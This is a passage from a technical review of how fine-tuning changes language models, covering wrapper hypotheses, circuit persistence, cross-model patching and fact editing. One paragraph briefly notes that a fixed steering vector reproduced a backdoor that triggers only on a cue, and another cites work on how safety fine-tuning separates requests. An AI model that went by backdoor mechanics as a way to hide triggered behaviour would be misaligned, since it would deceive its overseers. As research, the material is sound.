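| 0.1% | 80% of strings | 6.6 | 85.7 |
| 0.1% | Always | 17.5 | 0 |
| 30% | Never | 97.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 80% of strings | 87.4 | 100 |
| 30% | Always | 41.2 | 19.6 |

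*Grammar models after 10,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, tested on strings without the cue. Before fine-tuning, all of them counted a's almost perfectly. The first model scored 27.1% on b's and the second 99.9%.*

The score of exactly zero suggests that the model always answered with the number of a's plus one, which is wrong on every string without the cue. A model that guessed would sometimes be right. But the model with little practice on b also lost most of its accuracy on a's when there was no cue, so its answers alone would suggest that it had lost the ability to count them.

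### Evidence that the old ability remains

Jain and colleagues argue that in many such cases the model still has the old ability. If f is the function the model learned in pre-training, fine-tuning often produces g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation they call a wrapper. With the cue, f counts the a's and g adds one. They looked for the wrapper and the ability underneath it in three ways.

The first method was pruning. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The researchers calculated this loss on the old task, counting a's, and removed the weights or neurons with the largest w·g in a single step. In grammar models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on b's. In the compiled model, removing a single weight improved accuracy on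 a's by more than 60% (presumably percentage points, since accuracy started at about 10% or less). This worked only if the fine-tuning data had contained the cue.

A search that uses examples of the old task could in principle create the ability it appears to find, as masks on random networks do, but that is very unlikely here. A neuron in this experiment is one row of a weight matrix, and a model of this size has about 10,000 of them. Choosing 15 of them encodes roughly 160 bits, hundreds of times less than the choice of weights in a RoBERTa graft. Almost all of the counting procedure must therefore have come from the weights that remained.

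The second kind of evidence came from probes, linear classifiers that the researchers trained on the residual stream after each of the six layers to predict the number of a's. In most of the fine-tuned grammar models, the probes did about as well as in the pre-trained model, with the same pattern across layers. Probes give weaker evidence than pruning because they can find information that the model no longer uses. Attention spread over a string also produces averages that reveal letter counts, even in a model that never learned to count.

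For the third, they trained the fine-tuned models on the old task again. Models with plenty of earlier training on b recovered the counting of a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's in pre-training needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. Compared with that model, the fine-tuned models needed far fewer steps in the first case but only about a third fewer in the second, where the wrapper hypothesis has the most to explain. Recovery was about as fast after the researchers had trained a model to give wrong answers when asked about a's.

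They repeated the retraining and probing experiments with a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It had learned to include a plot twist on request, and they fine-tuned it to stop. The harshest version paired requests for a twist with stories that had none, after which only 12% of the model's stories contained one. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used to remove the ability. A comparison model that had never seen a twist in pre-training went from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and these differences could be due to chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

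### When the old ability does not survive

The effect of the learning rate is clearest in the compiled counter. After fine-tuning without the cue at 0.01, its head attended to both a's and b's, and brief retraining at 0.0001 restored the original counting. After fine-tuning at 0.1, the attention pattern was distorted, and retraining at 0.001 did not restore the ability. When the cue was always present during fine-tuning, the head kept attending to a's even at 0.1, because the shortcut depends on them.

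However, no learning rate is safe for every mechanism. Another compiled model sorted letters in its first layer and read out the fifth largest in its third. When the researchers fine-tuned it to pick a letter of a different rank, rates of 0.001 and above damaged the sorting. Only a rate of 0.0001 preserved the sorting and changed just the readout, and the model then scored 91%. In the grammar models, probes could no longer track the a's mainly when a higher learning rate was combined with little earlier training on b.

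The length of fine-tuning matters too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained on a grammar with several levels and then fine-tuned on data without some of its rules. The networks quickly stopped using those rules. Early in fine-tuning, retraining restored the rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after longer fine-tuning. At the bottom level, retraining was slower than learning from scratch at every stage, because it first had to undo the suppression of the rules.

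These conditions considerably narrow the wrapper hypothesis. A low learning rate limits how far the weights can move, so it is unsurprising that most of the mechanism survives. The cue was also designed so that a trivial change to the old counter would solve the new task. The experiments show that fine-tuning uses such a shortcut when one exists, but not how often ordinary tasks have one.

### Telling a switch from a mechanism

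A single weight can determine whether a model appears able to count, even if that weight does no counting. A weight mask that selects it identifies a switch for the skill rather than the mechanism that carries the count from the letters to the answer.

Grafting alone can't tell the two apart. Suppose that the compiled counter has learned to count b's from strings with exactly one more b than a's. There are two simple ways to do it:

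- **Added constant.** Tracr models have a direction in the residual stream that always holds a 1. Fine-tuning changes one weight, s, from 0 to 1, which adds this constant to the output. The answer becomes (1/x − 1) + s.
- **Redirected attention.** Fine-tuning changes two weights, so that the head attends to b's instead of a's. Now x = 1/(1 + number of b's), and the MLP layer works as before.

We can tell them apart by patching the signal that the changed weights produce between two strings that call for the same skill but have different answers. For example, the first string could have 2 a's and 3 b's, and the second 5 a's and 6 b's.

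| Experiment on the first string | Added constant | Redirected attention |
|---|---|---|
| Run the fine-tuned model | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the changed weights into the base model | 3 | 3 |
| Return the changed weights to their base values | 2 | 2 |
| Patch in their signal from the second string | 3 | 6 |

The first three experiments give the same answers for both versions, so a mask can be perfectly faithful and complete and still contain only a switch. Patching distinguishes the versions. The constant is 1 on both strings, so replacing it doesn't change the answer. Patching the redirected head's output from 1/4 to 1/7 changes the answer to 6. In the first version, the count is still in the old head's output, and patching that from 1/3 to 1/6 also changes the answer to 6.

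The attention maps suggest that the real compiled models resembled these two versions. When the cue was always present, the head kept attending only to a's. Without the cue, the head attended to b's if the learning rate was high enough.

The changed weights can pass the test without containing the whole mechanism, because both versions rely on the base model's MLP layer to turn x into a number. If that layer's output were zero, the first graft would answer 1 for every string and the second would answer 0.

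In a larger model, one component may hold both a switch and part of a mechanism, so patching its whole output would not separate the two. One could instead run the component on the same input with its base weights and with its grafted weights, and check whether the difference between the outputs varies with the answer. When patching between two inputs, both must also have the switch on. Jain and colleagues built a model that could count a's in response to any of three task tokens, then fine-tuned it to count b's using only one of them. The model no longer counted a's with that token, but it still counted them perfectly with the other two, provided that its pre-training had included enough training on b. Patching between prompts with different task tokens could therefore make a pure switch look like part of the counter. The same could happen with safety training, as *What Makes and Breaks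 Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that it makes safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters in the activations of two Llama models.

Panigrahi and colleagues did no patching in RoBERTa, so their grafts could be switches, parts of mechanisms or a mixture.

### Wrappers in larger models

Some later studies describe fine-tuning in larger language models as close to adding a constant. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined models that draw conclusions from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. The models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices. In many cases, this amounted to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, with all the weights frozen, had the same effect, even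 for a backdoor, where the model is supposed to change its behaviour only when a trigger appears. Since LoRA produced these constants by changing weight matrices, a change that is simple in the residual stream can be spread over many weights.

Fixed vectors can also account for much of what models gain from training on mathematical reasoning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that these vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly all the model-dataset pairs tested, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. The paper treats this as evidence that the base models already had the necessary abilities, which assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector trained in the last layer mostly made the answer more likely to begin with a word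 such as "To" or "Step", which is close to a pure switch.

The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that when performance drops, the model often still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. They reduced the drop by freezing the bottom layers. But *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports severe losses on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task. In one of them, medical training made Qwen3.5-4B much worse at math. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single moment can't show whether such an ability is gone or hidden. A successful repair by the method in *Spectral Unforgetting* wouldn't show this either, because the method has access to the base model's weights and could take the ability from there.

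*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning, and reports a change that a constant can't explain. The paper describes two vectors, one computed from the activations of a base model and one from those of a version fine-tuned for reasoning. Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model already had the signal, and fine-tuning changed what later components did with it, much as fine-tuning changed v2 in version A of the four-weight network.

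## What happens to a circuit when a model is fine-tuned

If fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, a circuit found in the base model should still work afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) reported that a circuit for tracking objects survived three kinds of fine-tuning, and that two of the fine-tuned models got better results from it. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed circuits through training on arithmetic and concluded that fine-tuning creates new ones, mainly by changing the connections between components.

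### Keeping track of boxes

Prakash and colleagues gave models a prompt that listed the contents of seven boxes, starting with something like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ending with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and naming one of the seven objects at random is right 14% of the time. The list mentions each object before its box, but the question mentions the box first, so a model can't just find a matching phrase and copy the next word.

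They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations users shared, Goat-7B on arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same problems without LoRA. None of this training involved boxes, but training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

The researchers searched for the circuit in Llama using path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. They started with the attention heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that send signals to those, and so on back through the model. They repeated the search in Goat and FLoat.

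| Heads | Where they work | What they do | In Llama | In Goat | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The box's label in the list | Attend to the statement about that box (exact role unclear) | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | The label in the question | Pick up the object's position in the list | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | The last token | Bring that position to the end of the prompt | 7 | 28 | 6 |
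| Value fetchers | The last token | Use the position to attend to the object and copy it | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | | | 72 | 175 | 54 |

*A head counts twice if it belongs to two groups.*

The researchers tested these roles by patching between unrelated prompts. For example, they took activations from a prompt whose answer was third in the list and inserted them into a prompt that listed different objects and had its answer first. If the patched heads carry a position, the model should name the third object in the second prompt's list, which is wrong for both prompts. They trained a mask over each group of heads to find the ones that had this effect. In Llama, 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried positions, while all 40 fetchers carried the object itself. These heads had the same roles in all four models.

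### The old circuit in the new models

To test a circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They left the circuit's heads and all the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66 | 66 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
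| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 | 81 | 76 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 | 72 | 79 | 82 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The 72 heads in Llama's circuit reach 73% accuracy in Goat, which is 89% of the full model's accuracy. This is the main evidence that the circuit persists, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. These heads account for only seven of the 16 points that Goat gained and six of the 16 that FLoat gained, so the rest of the improvement depends on other heads.

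Random sets of heads scored about zero in every model. This is a weak comparison because naming a random object from the list would score 14%, so these models had lost much more than the ability to match objects to boxes.

The circuits in Goat and FLoat have 175 heads each, and both include 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit. The added heads fall into the same four groups, so Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning extends the circuit without changing how it works. But the circuits differ in size partly because the researchers started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each of the other two models, then removed the ones that contributed little. Llama's circuit therefore could not have had more than 90 heads.

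Goat's circuit also works in Llama. Replacing the outputs of all the heads outside that circuit with their averages raises Llama's accuracy by 11 points, to 77%, without any change to its weights. The researchers suspect that some of those heads interfere with the right answer. If so, fine-tuning could have helped partly by suppressing them. FLoat's circuit raises Llama's accuracy by only three points, though, so the gain depends on which heads remain.

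None of these circuits is complete. When the researchers removed all 68 fetchers from the full Goat model, it still got 41% of the answers right, so other heads must be able to do part of what the fetchers do.

### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. They ran both models on the same prompt and inserted an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

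In the four-weight network, this experiment distinguished the two versions because inserting the fine-tuned h2 restored the new output only in version B. If a cross-model patch restores a skill, the weights that process the patched activation don't need to change. Fine-tuning must have changed something later in the network or on another path if the patch fails.

Inserting the outputs of Goat's value fetchers into Llama raised its accuracy to Goat's level, and the same experiment with FLoat gave the same result. Inserting the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy considerably. These insertions could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the models encode positions and objects, leaving Llama unable to use the new activations.

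However, fine-tuning may not have changed the fetchers' own weights. Their outputs reflect every earlier change, including any improvement in the positions they receive, just as h2 in version B reflects the change in u2. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran a narrower test on GPT-2 small fine-tuned on indirect object identification. They patched only the fine-tuned model's attention patterns, which record how much each head draws on each token, into the original model. This made the heads in the original circuit more effective, so part of the improvement was in which tokens the heads attended to, not just in what they copied.

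A patch can also transfer only some directions of an activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching 16 directions at layer 18, chosen from the differences between the two models' activations, recovered about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Patching the coordinates in what the paper calls the Fourier plane raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the base model was evidently missing something other than those coordinates.

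### When patching and grafting are the same experiment

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, patched the whole residual stream between models at one layer, for every token. The later layers receive nothing from the earlier ones except this stream, so patching the base model's stream into the fine-tuned model gives the same result as grafting the fine-tuned model's later layers into the base model, provided that the output layer is the same.

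Zhou's test compares all four combinations of base and fine-tuned early and late layers to check whether the fine-tuned late layers have more effect when they follow the fine-tuned early layers than when they follow the base ones. The difference between these two effects is the interaction. The table shows the test's results for the four-weight network on the input (2, 3), with h2 as the early part and v2 as the late part. The last row uses the base model in which u2 and v2 both start at 0.1.

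| Base model | Neither part fine-tuned | Only h2 | Only v2 | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Version B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Both weights at 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.43 |

In the last row, the fine-tuned v2 adds 0.27 to the output if h2 comes from the base model but 2.7 if h2 is fine-tuned too. The interaction is the difference between these two amounts, 2.43.

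Zhou applied the test at the first token where the base and fine-tuned models disagree. The score is how far the fine-tuned model's preferred token leads the base model's, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, layers 19 onwards (out of 32) moved this score on math prompts by 3.43 logits when they ran after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they ran after OpenMath2's own. So the late layers had their full effect even without the fine-tuned early layers.

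In instruction tuning, by contrast, the effect of the late layers depended on which early layers came before them. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's late layers moved the score by 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when they followed the tuned model's own. These figures cover only selected tokens and come from a single-author preprint, but they still show that a late-layer change can look important inside the fine-tuned model and do much less in the base model.

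### Learning arithmetic from a low start

Wang and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies mostly used tasks the base model was already good at, so they designed tasks it wasn't good at. They mainly studied Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 100 | 46.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
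| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 300 | 18.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 500 | 9.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Finding the least common multiple | 18.8 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0 | 98.6 | 100 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The LoRA figures are for rank 32, the largest version tested.*

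They searched for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints along the way, using the gradient-averaging version of edge attribution patching and keeping the top 5% of edges. On every task, the circuits kept more than 70% of the full model's performance, and on most they kept over 80%. To measure change, the researchers counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next:

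change rate = average number of parts added or removed per step / number of parts in the first circuit

The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes, and fewer parts changed as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and after full fine-tuning. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, while the added nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly changed. (Wang and colleagues went on to use these edge changes to decide which layers to train most, as the next section describes.)

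Edges would probably change more than nodes even if the differences between circuits were noise, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Suppose a node has three selected edges, each with an independent 20% chance of dropping out. The node would then drop out only 0.8% of the time. Nodes in Pythia-1.4B have many more selected edges on average. The model has about 400 nodes and, if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, about 230,000 possible edges. The top 5% would be more than 11,000 edges, or nearly 30 per node.

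An edge can also leave the circuit without becoming less important. The search always keeps the same share of edges, so an edge whose effect stays the same drops out if enough other edges come to have larger effects. The formula adds up the changes at every step, so an edge that leaves and later returns counts twice, even though the first and last circuits both contain it.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the circuit varies when the model stays the same by repeating the search after altering between 10% and 90% of the prompts. They found much more stable circuits in the pre-trained and fine-tuned models than in a model with random weights. But they didn't compare this variation with the changes between checkpoints, so it is unclear how many of the edge changes came from training.

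The stability of the nodes may not mean much either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models, using the same attribution method but selecting nodes directly. Circuits for different tasks had an average intersection over union of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. If circuits for logic puzzles and science questions share most of their nodes, we should expect two circuits for addition to share them too, regardless of what fine-tuning changed.

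### Why the two studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they describe circuits at different levels. Goat's circuit lacks 18 of the heads in Llama's and has 121 new ones. If all of fine-tuning is treated as a single step, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a node change rate of 193%. The study that argues for persistence therefore reports a large change in nodes, although the different starting lists exaggerate it. The study that argues for new circuits found that nodes changed relatively little.

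Prakash and colleagues claim that the same four groups of heads do the same jobs at the same tokens and pass information on in the same order. They did not measure how many individual edges changed, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what the nodes in their circuits do. Both could be right, since a model can use more heads for a job, or connect them differently, without changing the steps of the computation.

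In GPT-2, for example, Chhabra and colleagues found that some backup heads, which normally copy the right name only when the main heads fail, began copying it all the time after fine-tuning. One such head's direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The fine-tuned model still copied the name, but it used a different set of heads to do so.

The base model's initial ability probably also matters. GPT-2 gets about 98% of indirect object identification prompts right without fine-tuning, and its original circuit persisted even more clearly than Llama's. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the fine-tuned model's new circuit favoured the right name over the wrong one by 26.7 logits, and the original circuit's heads came within 0.4 logits of that. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly on the task, so direct training is not enough to replace a circuit.

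In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, it is unclear what the first circuit does. Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, and before fine-tuning, Pythia got more than 80% of the additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 wrong, so its circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers. Comparing it with the final circuit shows how producing wrong answers differs from producing right ones, but it doesn't show that a mechanism for addition has changed.

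In a controlled experiment relevant to initial ability, Zhou trained models to give answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version received the request in ordinary language, which the base model already understood, and the other received it as a made-up code such as "::DAX::". The answers, the amount of training and the size of the weight changes were practically the same, and both versions learned to give the right format at least 99.8% of the time. Learning the codes raised the interaction between early and late layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the interaction increased in all six pairs of runs.

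When the base model lacked part of the skill, fine-tuning made the early and late layers depend more on each other. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, although Zhou didn't look for circuits. Two of the three Llama runs with codes still had a negative interaction, so the effect was not uniform.

The disagreement could also come from a difference in method. Prakash and colleagues built their circuits from heads and treated every MLP layer as part of the computation, while Wang and colleagues ranked edges to and from both heads and MLP layers. When Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods on the same model and task, the circuits had an intersection over union of only 0.23, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

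The existing studies differ in both method and the base model's initial ability, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Prakash and Chhabra and their colleagues both used path patching on tasks that the base model could already do fairly well, while Wang and colleagues used attribution on tasks that it mostly could not. One could separate the two by running Wang and colleagues' search on Llama and FLoat with the box task. If many edges changed there as well, initial ability could not be the main explanation. Wang and colleagues' data could also be used to test whether low initial ability leads to more reorganisation. If it does, edges should change more for sums up to 500, where Pythia started at 10% accuracy, than for sums up to 100, where it started at 47%. Wang and colleagues plot the change rates for these tasks but don't compare them with initial accuracy.

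### What this suggests about sparse grafts

Neither study trained a weight mask, so predictions about a sparse graft are inferences. If Prakash and colleagues are right, a graft for the box task could be small, because the base model already has the steps the task needs. The grafted weights should also lie in the fetchers or earlier, since Llama could make full use of the fetchers' outputs without changes to later parts of the model. Each head in Llama-7B has about 2.1 million weights, so Goat's 68 fetchers make up about 2% of the model. If the improvement came entirely from the fetchers' own weights, a mask with that density would be enough.

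But much of the improvement could come from MLP layers, which these circuits include without testing. Sun and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed Llama's MLP weights more, on average, than its attention weights. A mask might even select weights outside the circuit. If some of Llama's heads do lower accuracy, a graft could improve it by weakening them. The mask would then select weights in heads that a search for useful components leaves out, even if both methods worked correctly.

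Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a graft for arithmetic would lie mostly in the middle layers. The RoBERTa masks were also densest there, but RoBERTa is a different kind of model and was doing different tasks. The graft need not be large, even though many edges changed. A head halfway up Pythia-1.4B sends its output to nearly 600 inputs in later layers, so changing that head's output weights could alter the scores of nearly 600 edges.

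We may learn more about the graft from how much the early and late layers depend on each other than from the number of changed edges. In OpenMath2, grafting the late layers alone has its full effect on the tokens that Zhou measured, so a sparse mask confined to those layers might work. In the instruction-tuned models, the late layers have less than a third of their usual effect without the fine-tuned early ones. A mask for those models would probably need weights from both early and late layers, and a search that tests one layer at a time would underestimate their effect.

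## Whether a circuit shows which weights to train or edit

If circuits and weight masks located the same thing, engineers could change a behaviour by finding the circuit that produces it and then editing or training the weights in that circuit's components. Researchers have tested this prediction both for changing a single fact in a finished model and for choosing which weights to fine-tune for a new task.

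### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two steps on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It used 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

They used causal tracing to find where the model carries each fact. Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a second prompt.

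1. Run the model on the prompt and save the outputs of its MLP layers.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject (here, the university's name), so that the right answer becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs at one token in five neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p with restored outputs − p with noise) / (p on the clean prompt − p with noise)

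For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some outputs raised it to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be 0.5. For each layer, the researchers kept the largest effect across all tokens.

They then edited the same facts, for example to make the model answer "Sweden" instead of "Spain". They tried four methods. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table from subjects to facts and writes one new entry into it. MEMIT does much the same but spreads the change over several layers. The other two methods use ordinary gradient training on one layer or on five adjacent layers, with a cap on how far each weight can move. The measure of success was

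rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME and MEMIT, used causal tracing to decide where to edit. Averaged over many facts, the tracing effects are largest in the early to middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But many of the 652 facts had their largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range these methods normally edit.

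### How little the trace predicts

Edits at a given layer did not generally work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there, as they would if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores is explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect, with a separate slope for each layer, raised this to 94.8%.

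That comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and most of it is probably the gap between the last layer and the others. But the researchers also tried four other editing problems, and success was less uniform in several of them.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing adds |
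|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the noisy run gave | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise in the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

*Ranges and maximums are over the four editing methods.*

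Fact Forcing is the task most favorable to tracing because it uses the same conditions as tracing, with a noisy subject and a true answer to restore. When five layers were trained, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance, and tracing explained 3.2 of the remaining 36.6 points. The relationship is statistically solid, but someone editing a model would still do better to ignore the trace and always pick an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to name the right country from a scrambled input.

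The researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, to check whether tracing had added little only because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. For ROME, tracing again added only 0.2 points. The results were similar with a second model, a second dataset and a version of tracing that sets activations to zero.

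These results cover short factual prompts, MLP layers and models of up to 6 billion parameters. A trace over layers is also much coarser than a circuit, since it has no edges and leaves out attention heads. The study tests only whether activation effects can identify the right layer, which is roughly the minimum we would expect from a circuit.

### Where a fact is carried and where it can be changed

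Hase and colleagues suggest that the layers where tracing finds a fact as the model processes a prompt can differ from the layers where an edit can change the answer. This can happen because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. On this view, many layers could have stored a given fact, and training happened to use some of them.

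They did not test this explanation, and they point out a problem with it. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect the location of an edit to matter more than it did.

Knowing which hidden unit carries a number does not always settle which weight to edit, as the four-weight network shows. After fine-tuning, the network outputs x1 + x2, and patching shows that h2 carries the second number. Suppose an editor wants the output on (2, 3) to be 9 instead of 5. Raising v2 from 1 to 7/3 does this, but so does raising v1 from 1 to 3, although h1 carries nothing about the second number. The two edits produce different outputs only on other inputs, such as (2, 6), where the first gives 16 and the second gives 12.

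For this reason, editors also check that a change carries over to paraphrases and does not affect similar subjects. For example, an edit that makes the model place Paris in another country should not change where it places Marseille. Tracing did not predict these outcomes well either, adding at most 2.7 points for paraphrases and 2 points for similar subjects.

The result also casts doubt on the common practice of confirming a location by changing the weights or activations there and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the same edit would have worked in many other places, its success is poor evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. This problem affects grafts less than edits, because a graft can only copy values that fine-tuning produced, while an editor can choose any values that work.

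Tracing did help in one respect, by drawing attention to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than another.

### Giving more capacity to layers whose edges changed

Choosing weights to train is an easier problem than choosing weights to edit, because training can adjust the values over many steps. Wang and colleagues, who followed circuits through arithmetic training, used their results to design a version of LoRA. LoRA normally gives its low-rank additions the same rank in every layer, and a higher rank means more numbers to adjust. CircuitLoRA varies the rank:

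1. Fine-tune the model once, and find its circuit before and after.
2. Add up the changes in edge scores for each layer.
3. Mark the five layers with the largest totals as critical (out of 24 in Pythia-1.4B).
4. Fine-tune the original model again, with rank 32 in the critical layers and rank 8 in the rest.

The published algorithm does not specify whether a changed edge counts towards the sender's layer or the receiver's. This matters because the changed weights could be in either layer.

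| Method | Trainable share | Sums up to 300 | Number sequences | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.44% | 78.3 | 79.6 | 84.4 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Five random layers at rank 32 | 0.72% | 77.5 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, each figure a mean of five runs.*

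CircuitLoRA beat rank-16 LoRA by 2.5 points on average with fewer trainable parameters, and it beat a version that added capacity to random layers by 4 points. That random version did barely better than using rank 8 in every layer. At face value, the changed edges can be used to find layers where more capacity helps.

Some of CircuitLoRA's advantage over the random control may come from faster training in the five critical layers rather than from the choice of those layers. Wang and colleagues gave the critical layers their own learning rates, usually higher than the 0.0003 used elsewhere, and report no such rates for the random control. CircuitLoRA's lead was largest on number sequences (10.5 points), where the critical layers had twice the ordinary rate. It was smallest on multiplication and division (0.5 points), where their rate was lower than the ordinary one, although every method scored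 close to 96% on that task.

Like grafting, CircuitLoRA needs a finished fine-tuning run, which it uses to choose its layers. Its success therefore doesn't show that one could have predicted the right weights from a circuit in the base model.

One experiment comes closer to using circuits for prediction. It tested two-step arithmetic such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which Pythia started at 0.9% accuracy. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 67.2% with critical layers chosen from the task's own circuit, 65.5% with layers chosen from the combined circuits for addition and multiplication, and 62.3% with random layers. An engineer who already had circuits for the simpler tasks could have used the combined circuits to choose layers before any training on the harder task.

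### Choosing components before training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether a circuit in the base model shows which weights to train. Their unit, the component, was a single weight matrix, either the query, key, value or output matrix of an attention head or a matrix in an MLP layer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks, including arithmetic and the sentiment of film reviews. At the same time, they trained it on science questions to preserve its general abilities.

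They compared three ways to train:

- **Free:** train every component.
- **Circuit:** find the 800 most important components in the base model, train those and freeze the rest.
- **Random:** train 800 random components, with the same split between attention and MLP layers.

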